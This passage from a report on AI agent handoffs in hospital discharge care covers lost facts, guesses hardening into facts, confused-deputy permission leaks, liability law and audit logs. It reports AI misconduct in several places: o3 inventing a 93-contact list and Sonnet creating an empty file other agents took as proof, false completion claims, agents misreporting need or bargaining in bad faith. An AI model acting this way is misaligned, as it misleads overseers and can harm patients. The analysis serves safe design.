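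Later studies of I-PASS found more consistent improvements in handoffs than in patient outcomes. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) followed residents at 32 hospitals, where good read-back rose from 31% to 83% of spoken handoffs. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) adds that major handoff-related adverse events fell by 47%, but residents reported these events themselves, and the survey's response rate was 58.6%. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found better handoffs for 18 months but no significant change in readmissions.

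Of the parts of I-PASS, contingency plans carry over best to agents, because a hospital can turn them into fixed rules. For example, if the scheduling agent has found no slot by 3 p.m., the harness returns the task to the discharge nurse, whatever the model produces.

Read-back needs more adaptation. A doctor who restates a case shows what she has understood, so her colleague can correct her, but a language model can repeat a paragraph perfectly and then ignore one sentence of it when it acts. A list of the receiving agent's planned actions in fixed fields would be more useful, because ordinary software can compare it with the request. If the sender asked for a visit and a blood test and the receiver lists only a visit, the software can stop the handoff.

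Nobody knows how much the checklist would achieve without the training and observation, since the nine hospitals introduced everything together.

### Facts that get lost

A handoff can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. For example, a medication agent reports that the ward stopped a patient's ramipril because of her kidneys. The coordinating agent reduces this to a list of the tablets she should take and passes it to the instructions agent. The list correctly omits ramipril, but her instructions then don't mention that it was stopped. She has half a box at home, so she goes on taking it.

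If a critical fact has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handoff, and the handoffs are independent, it survives five of them with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Most patients have more than one critical fact. The probability that four such facts all survive five handoffs is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With a probability of 0.99 per handoff, these figures would rise to 0.95 and 0.82.

The losses at each handoff probably aren't independent, though, because agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, they all drop the same 5% of facts, so a fact that survives the first handoff survives the rest, and its probability of surviving all five is still 0.95. That is better on average, but the losses then fall on the same kinds of patient every time, perhaps those whose drug the ward stopped for an unusual reason.

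Dependence between handoffs can also make information loss more likely. If each agent writes a shorter summary than the last, a fact reduced to half a clause after three handoffs is more likely to be lost at the fourth. But a later agent can recover a lost fact by reading the chart, so it helps to include a link to the original entry with the summary.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, which use a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request with no departure airport. The booking agent assumes its usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, the departure field would be empty, and the agent would have to ask.

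The equivalent on a discharge form is a field for drugs stopped and the reason. A form catches only the omissions its designers foresaw, and an agent can still write "none" when there is something to report. But a form is still likely to work better than asking a model to find gaps in free text, because automated judges miss most omissions.

Passing on the entire chart would avoid most omissions, but it would also give each agent more text to lose track of and more private information to leak. In one experiment cited by Reid and colleagues, models asked to summarise meetings for several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. The best compromise is probably a short form plus access to the parts of the chart the task requires.

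### Guesses that turn into facts

A patient's chart might not say why the ward stopped her ramipril. The medication agent writes that the reason was probably low blood pressure. The coordinating agent omits "probably" from its summary, and the instructions agent tells the patient to restart the tablet once her home blood pressure readings are normal. If the ward stopped the drug because it was worried about her kidneys, this advice could hurt her.

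Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

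Later readers of an EHR tend to believe its entries. A false diabetes entry got a healthy man in London invited to an eye screening. If an agent writes its guess into the chart, the next agent to read it may mistake that guess for independent confirmation.

Later agents don't reliably correct the errors of earlier ones. Reid and colleagues describe Barrak's test of a pipeline in which one agent planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, such as agents withholding information or not asking for clarification.

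Agreement between agents is not proof that they are right. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents can also persuade each other of wrong answers. In one experiment, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

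These experiments did not test hospital handoffs, and the rates there would differ. The false claims of completion in BABA-Bench are more relevant, because an agent that relied on such a summary when taking over a case would start from a false premise about a third of the time.

A mix of models may help somewhat, but the agents in the AI Village already came from different companies. It seems more promising to record the source of each important statement, and whether anyone has checked it, in separate fields. "Low blood pressure; inferred from readings; not confirmed by the ward" is harder to shorten into an unqualified claim than a sentence with "probably" in it. An agent that checks another's work should also read the chart before seeing the other agent's conclusion.

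### Requests mistaken for permission

The agent that handles insurers and scheduling needs evidence that a patient qualifies for home oxygen. The hospital doesn't let it read clinical notes, so it asks the medication agent, which can. The medication agent sends the whole chart, including psychiatric notes, and the scheduling agent forwards it to the insurer. The insurer now has the patient's psychiatric history without the agreement of anyone entitled to share it, even though neither agent bypassed a technical barrier.

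An agent that lacks a permission can get an agent that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent treats the request as proof of authorisation. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind a prompt.

Reid and colleagues propose two controls, the first of which is to narrow authority at each step of the delegation chain.

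| Who acts | What the authority covers |
| --- | --- |
| Ward doctor | The care of all her patients |
| Coordinating agent | Preparing this patient for discharge |
| Insurer-and-scheduling agent | Requesting oxygen cover and booking visits for this patient |
| A calling agent that it uses | Asking one clinic for one appointment, until 5 p.m. today |

Each row may include only what the row above it includes. If someone plants a malicious instruction in a message to the calling agent, the worst result is a bad appointment.

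Narrowing alone doesn't protect the psychiatric notes, because the medication agent has a legitimate reason to read the chart. The hospital's software also has to check whose task the agent is carrying out. With that check, the medication agent couldn't send the notes at the scheduling agent's request, because the scheduling agent's authority never covered them.

Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application limited access to another, is poorly suited to chains of delegation between agents. Its tokens stay the same until they expire, and each further delegation needs another token nested with the first. Ibrahim and Li instead keep a live record of who has delegated what to whom.

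People in hospitals sometimes ask others to do things they aren't authorized to do themselves, as when a nurse asks a doctor for a prescription. This is safe because the doctor makes her own decision. When an agent has more authority than the agent making the request, it also needs a basis for acting other than the request, such as a rule that covers the case or a clinician's approval.

The other control is to check an agent's authorisation again at each privileged action, meaning any action that requires special permission. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. In a hospital, an agent might check at nine that a patient consents to sharing her records. If she withdraws consent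 at noon and the agent doesn't check again, it could still send them at two.

Ordinary software can provide fresh authorisation by checking the current permission just before the action. Asking a person each time would bring back confirmation. Withdrawing a permission should also interrupt work already under way, including the work of any agents that the first agent started.

### Tasks that nobody is doing

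Agents can keep exchanging requests about a task without completing it. For example, an insurer might refuse to approve home oxygen without a discharge date, while the coordinating agent won't set a date until the insurer approves the oxygen. Every request gets a reply, so the log shows activity even though neither side makes a decision.

Arora and colleagues propose that the coordinating agent pass an unresolved conflict to a clinician after a set number of attempts, or to the on-call clinician if time runs out. The count has to stay with the task as it moves between agents. If each agent keeps its own count and restarts from zero whenever the task comes back, the agents can pass the task back and forth indefinitely.

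A task can also stop without anyone noticing. Once the insurer approves the oxygen, the insurer-and-scheduling agent marks its work complete and tells the coordinating agent. The coordinating agent's plan lists the order to the oxygen supplier under "insurance and scheduling", so it marks the order complete too. Each agent has acted as if the other had placed the order, and the patient goes home to find no oxygen there.

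To prevent this, the sender should keep the task until the receiver accepts it, and nobody should mark it complete without evidence of the result, such as a confirmed delivery for an oxygen order.

### The unknown queue

The roughly 11,000 orders in the VA's unknown queue got stuck in much the same way, although no AI agent was involved. The VA inspector general's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) explains how they got there.

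In the VA's EHR, clinicians ordering a scan or a follow-up visit chose a location from a drop-down menu. The menu included some locations that the software hadn't matched to that kind of order. If a clinician picked one of these, the EHR accepted her signature and showed the order as successfully placed, but sent it to the "unknown queue" instead of the chosen location.

Four days after the VA's system went live in Spokane, Washington, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Clinicians believed the department had received these orders, but they had never arrived. The vendor's service desk found more than 2,000 missing orders. Until March 2022, the VA couldn't generate a list of them itself and had to get one from the vendor. Staff had to cancel each order and enter it again.

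In March 2021, a doctor ordered an appointment with a pharmacist for a patient whose diabetes was out of control. The patient got the appointment 14 months later, after a second order. By then another doctor had diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The VA classed this as minor harm, and the kidney disease might have developed even without the delay. Assessing and repairing an initial 1,286 orders took roughly 1,050 hours of staff time, or about 50 minutes each.

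The VA's deputy secretary objected to the inspector general's account, writing that orders go unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes, and that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, should not have been counted. The inspector general rejected both points and noted that the VA's previous system alerted the clinician to an invalid order and blocked her from signing it. This is a strong reply because it shows that software could have caught the human error.

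The vendor removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022, but orders continued to go to the wrong place. In June 2022, the official in charge of the new EHR told the inspector general that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspector general's staff had checked it that morning and found 522.

These orders were already structured handoffs, with fixed fields and a menu, so a form alone isn't enough. When an agent places an order and gets back "success", that means only that the software accepted it. A hospital can check for missing orders by comparing the number sent with the number that departments have accepted. If agents sent 400 orders yesterday and departments accepted 391, someone should look for the other nine this morning.

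### Three tiers of shared governance

A hospital can impose all these controls on its own agents but has less power over agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

| Tier | Rules that the agents share | What the hospital controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | All the agents and the records of what passes between them | The discharge system |
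| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common framework | Its own agent, plus whatever the framework provides | A hospital's agent and an insurer's, under a contract |
| Open environment | None that the hospital can rely on | Its own agent only | An unidentified AI assistant that contacts the booking line |

Using a vendor's model doesn't move a hospital out of the first tier, because the hospital and the vendor are jointly running one agent. The tier changes when a patient connects an AI assistant to the hospital's booking service, and the hospital may not know this has happened. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may misclassify services they designed for human callers.

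### A hospital's agent and an insurer's

The new standard interfaces for prior authorisation will help hospitals and insurers agree on message formats when they connect their agents, but the two sides may still interpret the same message differently. Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to each side. The insurer's agent might use it for a treatment that qualifies for cover, while the hospital's agent records it as a promise to pay and tells the patient that her oxygen will be free.

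The two organisations' interests also differ, because the hospital wants the oxygen approved and the insurer wants to avoid paying for oxygen that patients don't need. An agent set up to get as many approvals as possible might mark every request as urgent, even if nobody told it to. Agents have bargained in bad faith in simulations, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need. If enough hospitals' agents marked every request as urgent, the label would no longer help patients whose need is urgent.

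The two organisations can reduce these risks by defining terms such as "authorised" and "urgent" in their contract. They can also require their agents to exchange a structured statement of what they are agreeing to before either commits, as a kind of read-back between organisations. If each side must sign its own records, investigators can put the two halves together when the organisations dispute who made a mistake. Reid and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before commitments take effect, which is reasonable for a wheelchair but dangerous when a patient can't leave hospital without oxygen.

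The hospital can't take back information once the insurer has it. To limit what goes out by mistake, the hospital's agent can work with placeholders instead of the patient's name and results, while separate software inserts the real values only in fields the insurer is entitled to receive. The two organisations should also test their agents together, with deliberate faults such as a late reply or a contradictory answer, because neither can inspect the other's agent.

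### A patient's agent and a booking agent

The tier is less obvious when a patient's own AI agent contacts a hospital's booking agent. If the patient has signed in and accepted terms that cover using an agent, federated governance applies and the hospital sets the rules. If she hasn't, or if the hospital can't rely on her agent to follow the terms, the hospital should treat the encounter as an open environment.

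In an open environment, Reid and colleagues advise treating whatever the other agent sends as untrusted. For example, a patient's agent might tell a hospital's booking agent that it is acting for her and that her doctor has agreed to move her scan to Friday. The message alone doesn't prove who she is, whether she authorised the agent or what her doctor decided. The hospital's software can check her sign-in, look for a record that she authorised the agent, and find the doctor's order in the EHR. If any of these is missing, the booking agent can still give out opening hours or pass the request to a receptionist.

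Whatever the patient's agent writes, the booking system should let it change only her own appointments, a limit that the gym's booking software lacked.

Reid and colleagues describe a more ambitious alternative, in which agents with broad powers use shared identity registries and reputation systems to decide which other agents to trust. They consider this infrastructure largely immature. For now, a hospital has good reason to choose a narrow booking agent with few tools, even though some patients will find it inflexible.

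Patients' agents can also cause trouble collectively even when each behaves sensibly. If 200 agents each hold three appointments while their patients decide, they tie up 600 slots for 200 people, and everyone else finds the clinic full. Piatti and colleagues found a similar pattern in GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. A clinic can prevent this shortage of appointments by limiting how many slots each patient, rather than each agent, may hold at once, since one person can run several agents under different names.

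## Who answers for an action passed between agents

When a chain of agents harms a patient, responsibility for the harm can mean several things. Anything that helped cause the harm, including software, is causally responsible. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. On the traditional view, a person deserves blame only if she had some control over what happened and knew or should have known about it. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation. Accountability is the duty to explain what went wrong and put it right, and an organisation can have that duty without being at fault.

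A doctor who carelessly prescribes the wrong drug is responsible in all four senses. When a chain of agents causes the harm, someone different may be responsible in each sense.

### A missing allergy

Suppose a patient with chronic lung disease is going home after a chest infection. An antibiotic gave her a rash on the ward, and a doctor recorded a penicillin allergy. The medication agent leaves the allergy out of its summary. A second agent drafts her discharge instructions from that summary and tells her that if her cough gets worse, she should start the antibiotics she keeps at home. A third agent sends the instructions. The tablets at home are amoxicillin, which she doesn't know is a penicillin. She takes them and has a severe reaction.

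The nurse supervising the agents saw none of this, because the hospital's software neither showed her the message nor gave her a way to hold it. (Arora and colleagues prohibit their discharge system from sending instructions to patients, but this hospital allows it.)

| Sense of responsibility | Who or what answers for the reaction |
| --- | --- |
| Causal | The medication agent's omission, the two later steps, and the decision to connect the agents without an allergy check |
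| Moral | Probably the managers who made that decision, if they could have foreseen the danger; not the nurse |
| Legal | Unsettled, but most likely the hospital and perhaps a vendor |
| Accountability | The hospital, whoever was at fault |

Only the first agent made the error, but the harm would not have happened without all three. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, note that agents make accountability for errors harder to assign when they contribute to medical decisions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there may be no traceable causal connection between an agent's decision and any particular person. That is plausible for the omission, which nobody chose, but somebody chose to let the third agent send instructions unchecked, and the hospital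 should be able to identify that person.

### The argument that the clinician stays responsible

A common view is that delegating work to an agent changes nothing about who is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A clinician is responsible for the care of her patients.
2. Handing a task to someone else doesn't hand over the responsibility unless the recipient can bear it.
3. An AI agent can't bear responsibility.
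4. The clinician handed the task to the agent.
5. She is therefore still responsible for what the agent does.

The third premise holds for now. An agent has no licence to lose and no money to pay with. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* also points out that a patient can't sue a machine that has no legal personhood.

The first two premises have wide professional support. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, holds that physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions. Human accountability is also a main theme of the Federation of State Medical Boards' guidance (FSMB, 2024). In Japan, a 2018 ministry notification treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* questions whether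 "tool" is still adequate now that AI has more influence on triage and decisions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) discusses a New Jersey case in which a weight-loss program recommended a combination of two drugs. The firm expected courts to hold that the prescribing doctor had a duty to use proper medical judgement and couldn't delegate it to the program.

In all of these, a clinician receives a recommendation and then decides. Xu and colleagues similarly hold the professional who approves a decision clinically responsible for it. Nobody approved the instructions about amoxicillin, so this principle doesn't establish who is responsible for them.

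The fourth premise is false in the allergy case, because the hospital gave the agents their tasks and the nurse was just on shift. It would be true of a doctor who chose to switch on an agent for her own patients. Even then, the second premise supports less than it seems to. A doctor who delegates to a nurse has to choose someone competent, give clear instructions and be available for questions, but she isn't to blame for every slip the nurse makes.

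The argument also assumes that a person can be responsible for something she could neither see nor stop. This is true in two of the four senses of responsibility. The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they couldn't have prevented, and a hospital's chief executive may have to explain an error she learned of only afterwards. But blame requires control at some point, though not necessarily at the moment of the harm. If the nurse had switched off her notifications at the start of the shift, she couldn't have seen the message either, but she would be partly to blame.

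Giving a staff member a screen and a stop button doesn't settle whether she answers for the messages agents send. If she has 20 outgoing messages to read in a shift, failing to look at them is careless. If she has 300 and each takes two minutes, reading them all takes ten hours, which is longer than many shifts, so she couldn't have checked them all even though she could have stopped any one of them.

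### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish used "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though that part protects the people inside. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to teams of agents. A coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while each of those agents controls its own step without the wider context. Because responsibility is unclear within the system, blame easily falls on the nearest person.

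The Department of Veterans Affairs came close to blaming the nearest person when its deputy secretary said clinicians' data entry had sent orders to the unknown queue, although the software had offered the clinicians the invalid locations. Such blame is unfair and leaves the cause in place. If the hospital disciplines the nurse in the allergy case, the agents will omit the next patient's allergy in the same way.

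One option is to make the organisation liable. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place all responsibility on the people who configure an agent's operating limits, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) so that a firm can't use the agent's supposed reasoning as an excuse. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) finds a precedent in corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. In the allergy case, this gives the hospital the right incentive, since it can add a fixed check that compares every drug in an outgoing message with the allergy list. But a hospital can't inspect a vendor's model, and a small clinic might give up a useful agent rather than insure against errors it can't predict.

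Doctors want to shift more of the burden to developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for laws protecting physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for the product's harmful errors. The AMA is lobbying for its members, but it has a good point about errors a doctor can't detect, such as a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. A developer can be equally unable to detect an error caused by the hospital's own settings.

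The AMA's October framework for agentic AI offers a better general rule. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the allergy case, the nurse has little of any of these. The hospital controls the connections between the agents, and the vendor should know how often its model omits things. The framework isn't binding, but under it the hospital and the vendor would share responsibility.

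Health systems and AI companies can also divide liability by contract, though they may not agree on how. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control agents and answer for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance in Utah as a sign that technology companies may accept a share of the liability.

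*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask a person for new authority. An agent owns nothing, so this would work only if its vendor or operator accepted the liability and could afford to pay. A firebreak before the sending agent would have forced somebody either to accept liability for the instructions or to ask the nurse.

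### What health professionals and developers expect

Two interview studies published in 2026 suggest that clinicians already expect to take the blame. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers recruited volunteers through 30 clinics and departments, professional networks and referrals. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard explanation of agentic AI, followed by mostly open questions. The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, which develops themes from the transcripts and treats the researchers' own interpretation as part of the method. A second researcher read five transcripts to suggest other interpretations.

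One of the five themes was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". A physician said that if something goes wrong, "in the end it's still me who is responsible", but feared that as systems decide more, "you slowly lose control over your own work". The physician expected to end up in something close to the moral crumple zone.

Nurses talked more about dealing with the consequences. One said that after an error, "the patient isn't going to talk to the AI about it", so staff would have to respond even if they hadn't made the decision. This accountability is separate from blame and would probably fall to nurses under any liability rule. Another nurse expected never to feel finished with work, because the system would keep running after she had completed her own tasks.

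These are mostly expectations about agents the participants hadn't used. A small group of volunteers can't show how common such views are, and the opening explanation may have influenced what they said.

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, people who introduce AI into clinical work, and users. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers coded about 577 pages of transcript using grounded theory, which builds categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. The sample leans heavily towards AI research, and only two participants, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, appear as clinical end users.

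Participants disagreed about what "agentic" means, but nearly all said that clinical systems marketed as autonomous still need human oversight. One participant called these systems "0% autonomous". Participants also doubted existing evaluations, and a professor of medicine said the field doesn't yet know which metrics matter. Without agreed tests, it is hard to say whether a hospital was careless to deploy an agent.

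Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that there is an "accountability vacuum", in which developers call their systems mere tools, the organisations that deploy them point to the vendors' marketing, and clinicians remain liable. They also cite Habli and colleagues, who argue that nobody involved in AI-assisted care fully meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability. "Vacuum" isn't quite the right word, since one participant said surgeons are "on the hook" for what happens, but nobody both answers for an error and has the power to prevent the next one.

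### Malpractice and the hospital's liability for its staff

In the United States, a patient harmed by poor care usually sues for malpractice, which is professional negligence. The patient must show that a clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* defines that standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

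A doctor who receives AI advice may be liable for following a harmful recommendation or for ignoring a good one, which Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe as a double bind. The nurse in the allergy case has a better defence, because no reasonable nurse can act on a message her software never shows her.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. In *Bain v. Colbert County Northwest Alabama Health Care Authority* (2017, Justia), a widow whose husband had died of an aneurysm 20 days after visiting the emergency room argued that the hospital was liable for its nurses and an emergency physician. According to Legal Newsline, she lost because the nurses hadn't breached the standard of care and the physician was a contractor rather than an employee.

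Vicarious liability is hard to apply to agents because it requires a negligent person, and an agent isn't a person. If the nurse did nothing wrong, the hospital can't be held liable through her. The injured patient would do better to argue that the hospital itself was negligent in letting the agents send instructions without an allergy check. Anderson told Tanner that the health system is the responsible party "right now" when something goes wrong.

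### Product liability and the American cases

A patient can also sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. American courts haven't settled how far this applies to software. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) found little case law and analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software. The claims mostly concerned defects in software that manages care or resources, physicians' use of software in their decisions, or malfunctioning software.

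Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Stanford HAI that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. This gives vendors an incentive to make errors hard to trace.

Developers may have a weaker defence when their agents deal directly with patients. Holland & Knight explain that almost all states follow the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing physician. A software vendor might try a similar argument by pointing to the clinician who reviews its output, but there is no such clinician if the agent messages the patient directly.

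No published court decision appears to concern an AI agent that acted in a patient's care. The case closest in structure is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (Justia), an Alabama case about ordinary screening software. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran the tests, and HeartWise's staff in Texas entered the measurements into its software, which produced a report listing his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and in effect told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before his death.

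In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes this to a licence that left final responsibility for interpreting scans with the clinic. Bettelheim reports only that HeartWise escaped liability, but the court also revived a fraud claim against it. There was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's statements about its program. The court also reopened the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds. These rulings didn't decide who was at fault, but they suggest that a vendor can't safely advertise an agent as autonomous while relying on a contract that describes it as a mere aid.

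In a newer case, Florida pastor Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had kept him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026)). His claims include negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine (Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. A ruling could clarify what developers owe to patients, but the case involves no hospital or handoff.

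### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

A revised EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers (The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026)). Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault (Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026)). A product is generally defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect.

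In the allergy case, the patient would therefore not have to show that anyone at the vendor was careless. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. This reverses the incentive Mello describes, because a company that can't or won't show how its agent reached a decision is in a worse position.

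Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* warns that, under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, even by reconfiguring it, may count as its manufacturer. This rule could conceivably cover a hospital that connects three vendors' agents in a way none of the vendors intended, although Eversheds Sutherland describes the rule as applying to those who put the modified product back on the market.

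Older agents stay under the previous rules, but vendors update agents often, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a substantial modification or update after 9 December may bring an existing product under the new ones. Countries have been slow to adopt the directive. By June, only Hungary had passed its law implementing it, and ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

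The directive generally doesn't cover services, so national law still governs a claim that the hospital supervised its agents carelessly. The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to address gaps in ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Britain is further behind, with its Law Commission consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

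### What a log must hold

Under any of these rules, someone has to find out which step went wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom. For the message about amoxicillin, a useful log might contain the following.

| What the log records | Entry for this message |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Discharge instructions sent to the patient at 2:32 p.m., with the full text |
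| Who delegated it | The coordinating agent, under a policy that the chief nurse approved on March 3 |
| Limits | May send instructions to discharged patients; may not start or change a drug |
| Evidence | The medication summary, and the exact chart text that the medication agent received |
| System | Model version, instructions and tools for each of the three agents |
| Assumptions and unknowns | Assumes that the summary lists all allergies; nobody has checked this |
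| Review | No allergy check ran; no person saw the message |
| Who answers | The manager in charge of the discharge agents, by name |

The evidence entry lets investigators tell apart three failures that would injure the patient in the same way. If the chart text that reached the medication agent included the allergy, the agent omitted it, and investigators need to examine both the vendor and the hospital's testing. If the chart contained the allergy but the text that reached the agent didn't, the fault is in the connection between the chart and the agent. If the ward doctor never saved the allergy, the doctor made the original mistake and the agents worked from a false record.

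The harness (the software surrounding the agents) has to write the log as events happen. An agent can produce a fluent explanation afterwards, but *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls such explanations a "mirage" and recommends relying only on records the harness captures at the time. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), today's agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication that accountability depends on, so each of the three agents needs at least its own login.

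Dykstra wants evidence, assumptions and remaining unknowns recorded and kept current as the system changes. These records can help before anyone is hurt. An auditor who saw "assumes that the summary lists all allergies" beside hundreds of messages would have reason to test that assumption.

Hospitals need to keep what each agent received and produced, as well as the model version, because nobody may be able to run that version by the time someone sues. Winters sued in July over advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired in February. Under the EU directive, someone can sue up to 25 years later over an injury that is slow to appear.

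A log makes an action traceable to a person only if the hospital has made someone responsible for that action. Xu and colleagues refer to a "designated operational owner" for work that no clinician approves. That owner should be able to switch off the agents and change their limits. If the hospital lists whichever nurse is on shift as the owner, the blame will fall on someone who could do neither.

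## When an agent should stop

The person who owns a group of agents may be able to switch them off, but she can't watch them around the clock. The hospital therefore has to set stop conditions in advance, which are the circumstances in which an agent must stop acting. For example, an agent that phones patients about abnormal test results might have to stop after three unanswered calls to the same patient.

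Stopping differs from finishing, pausing, refusing and escalating. An agent finishes when the task is done. It pauses when it keeps the task and carries on later, usually once somebody has answered a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates asking for clarification from deferring to someone else because an agent that asks keeps control. An agent refuses when it declines a task it should never begin, such as prescribing an opioid. It escalates when it passes a case to a person, which it can do without stopping. For example, an agent on the phone with a patient before a colonoscopy might report the patient's chest pain to a nurse and stay on the line.

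An agent can also stop without escalating, which may be dangerous. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* tested five small language models on 400 invented care episodes. In one episode, a request to give a patient potassium relied on her morning result of 3.1, but a newer result was 5.9, with a note that burst red cells might have distorted it. One model described the danger correctly and then abstained. The patient didn't get potassium that could have harmed her, but no clinician learned that her level might be dangerously high.

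The right response depends on what is missing. Armesto and Kolb would have an agent ask when the request is ambiguous, look for a better source when the evidence is out of date, and escalate or abstain when the agent lacks approval.

### Kinds of stop condition

| Condition | Clinical example | What can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on attempts | Three calls about an abnormal result go unanswered | A counter |
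| Deadline | The insurer hasn't approved home oxygen by 3 p.m. on the day of discharge | A clock |
| Missing data | A patient wants a heart-failure drug renewed, but her chart has no recent potassium result | A search of the record |
| Uncertainty above a threshold | The agent can't tell which of two drugs a patient means by "the water pill" | A score from the agent or another model |
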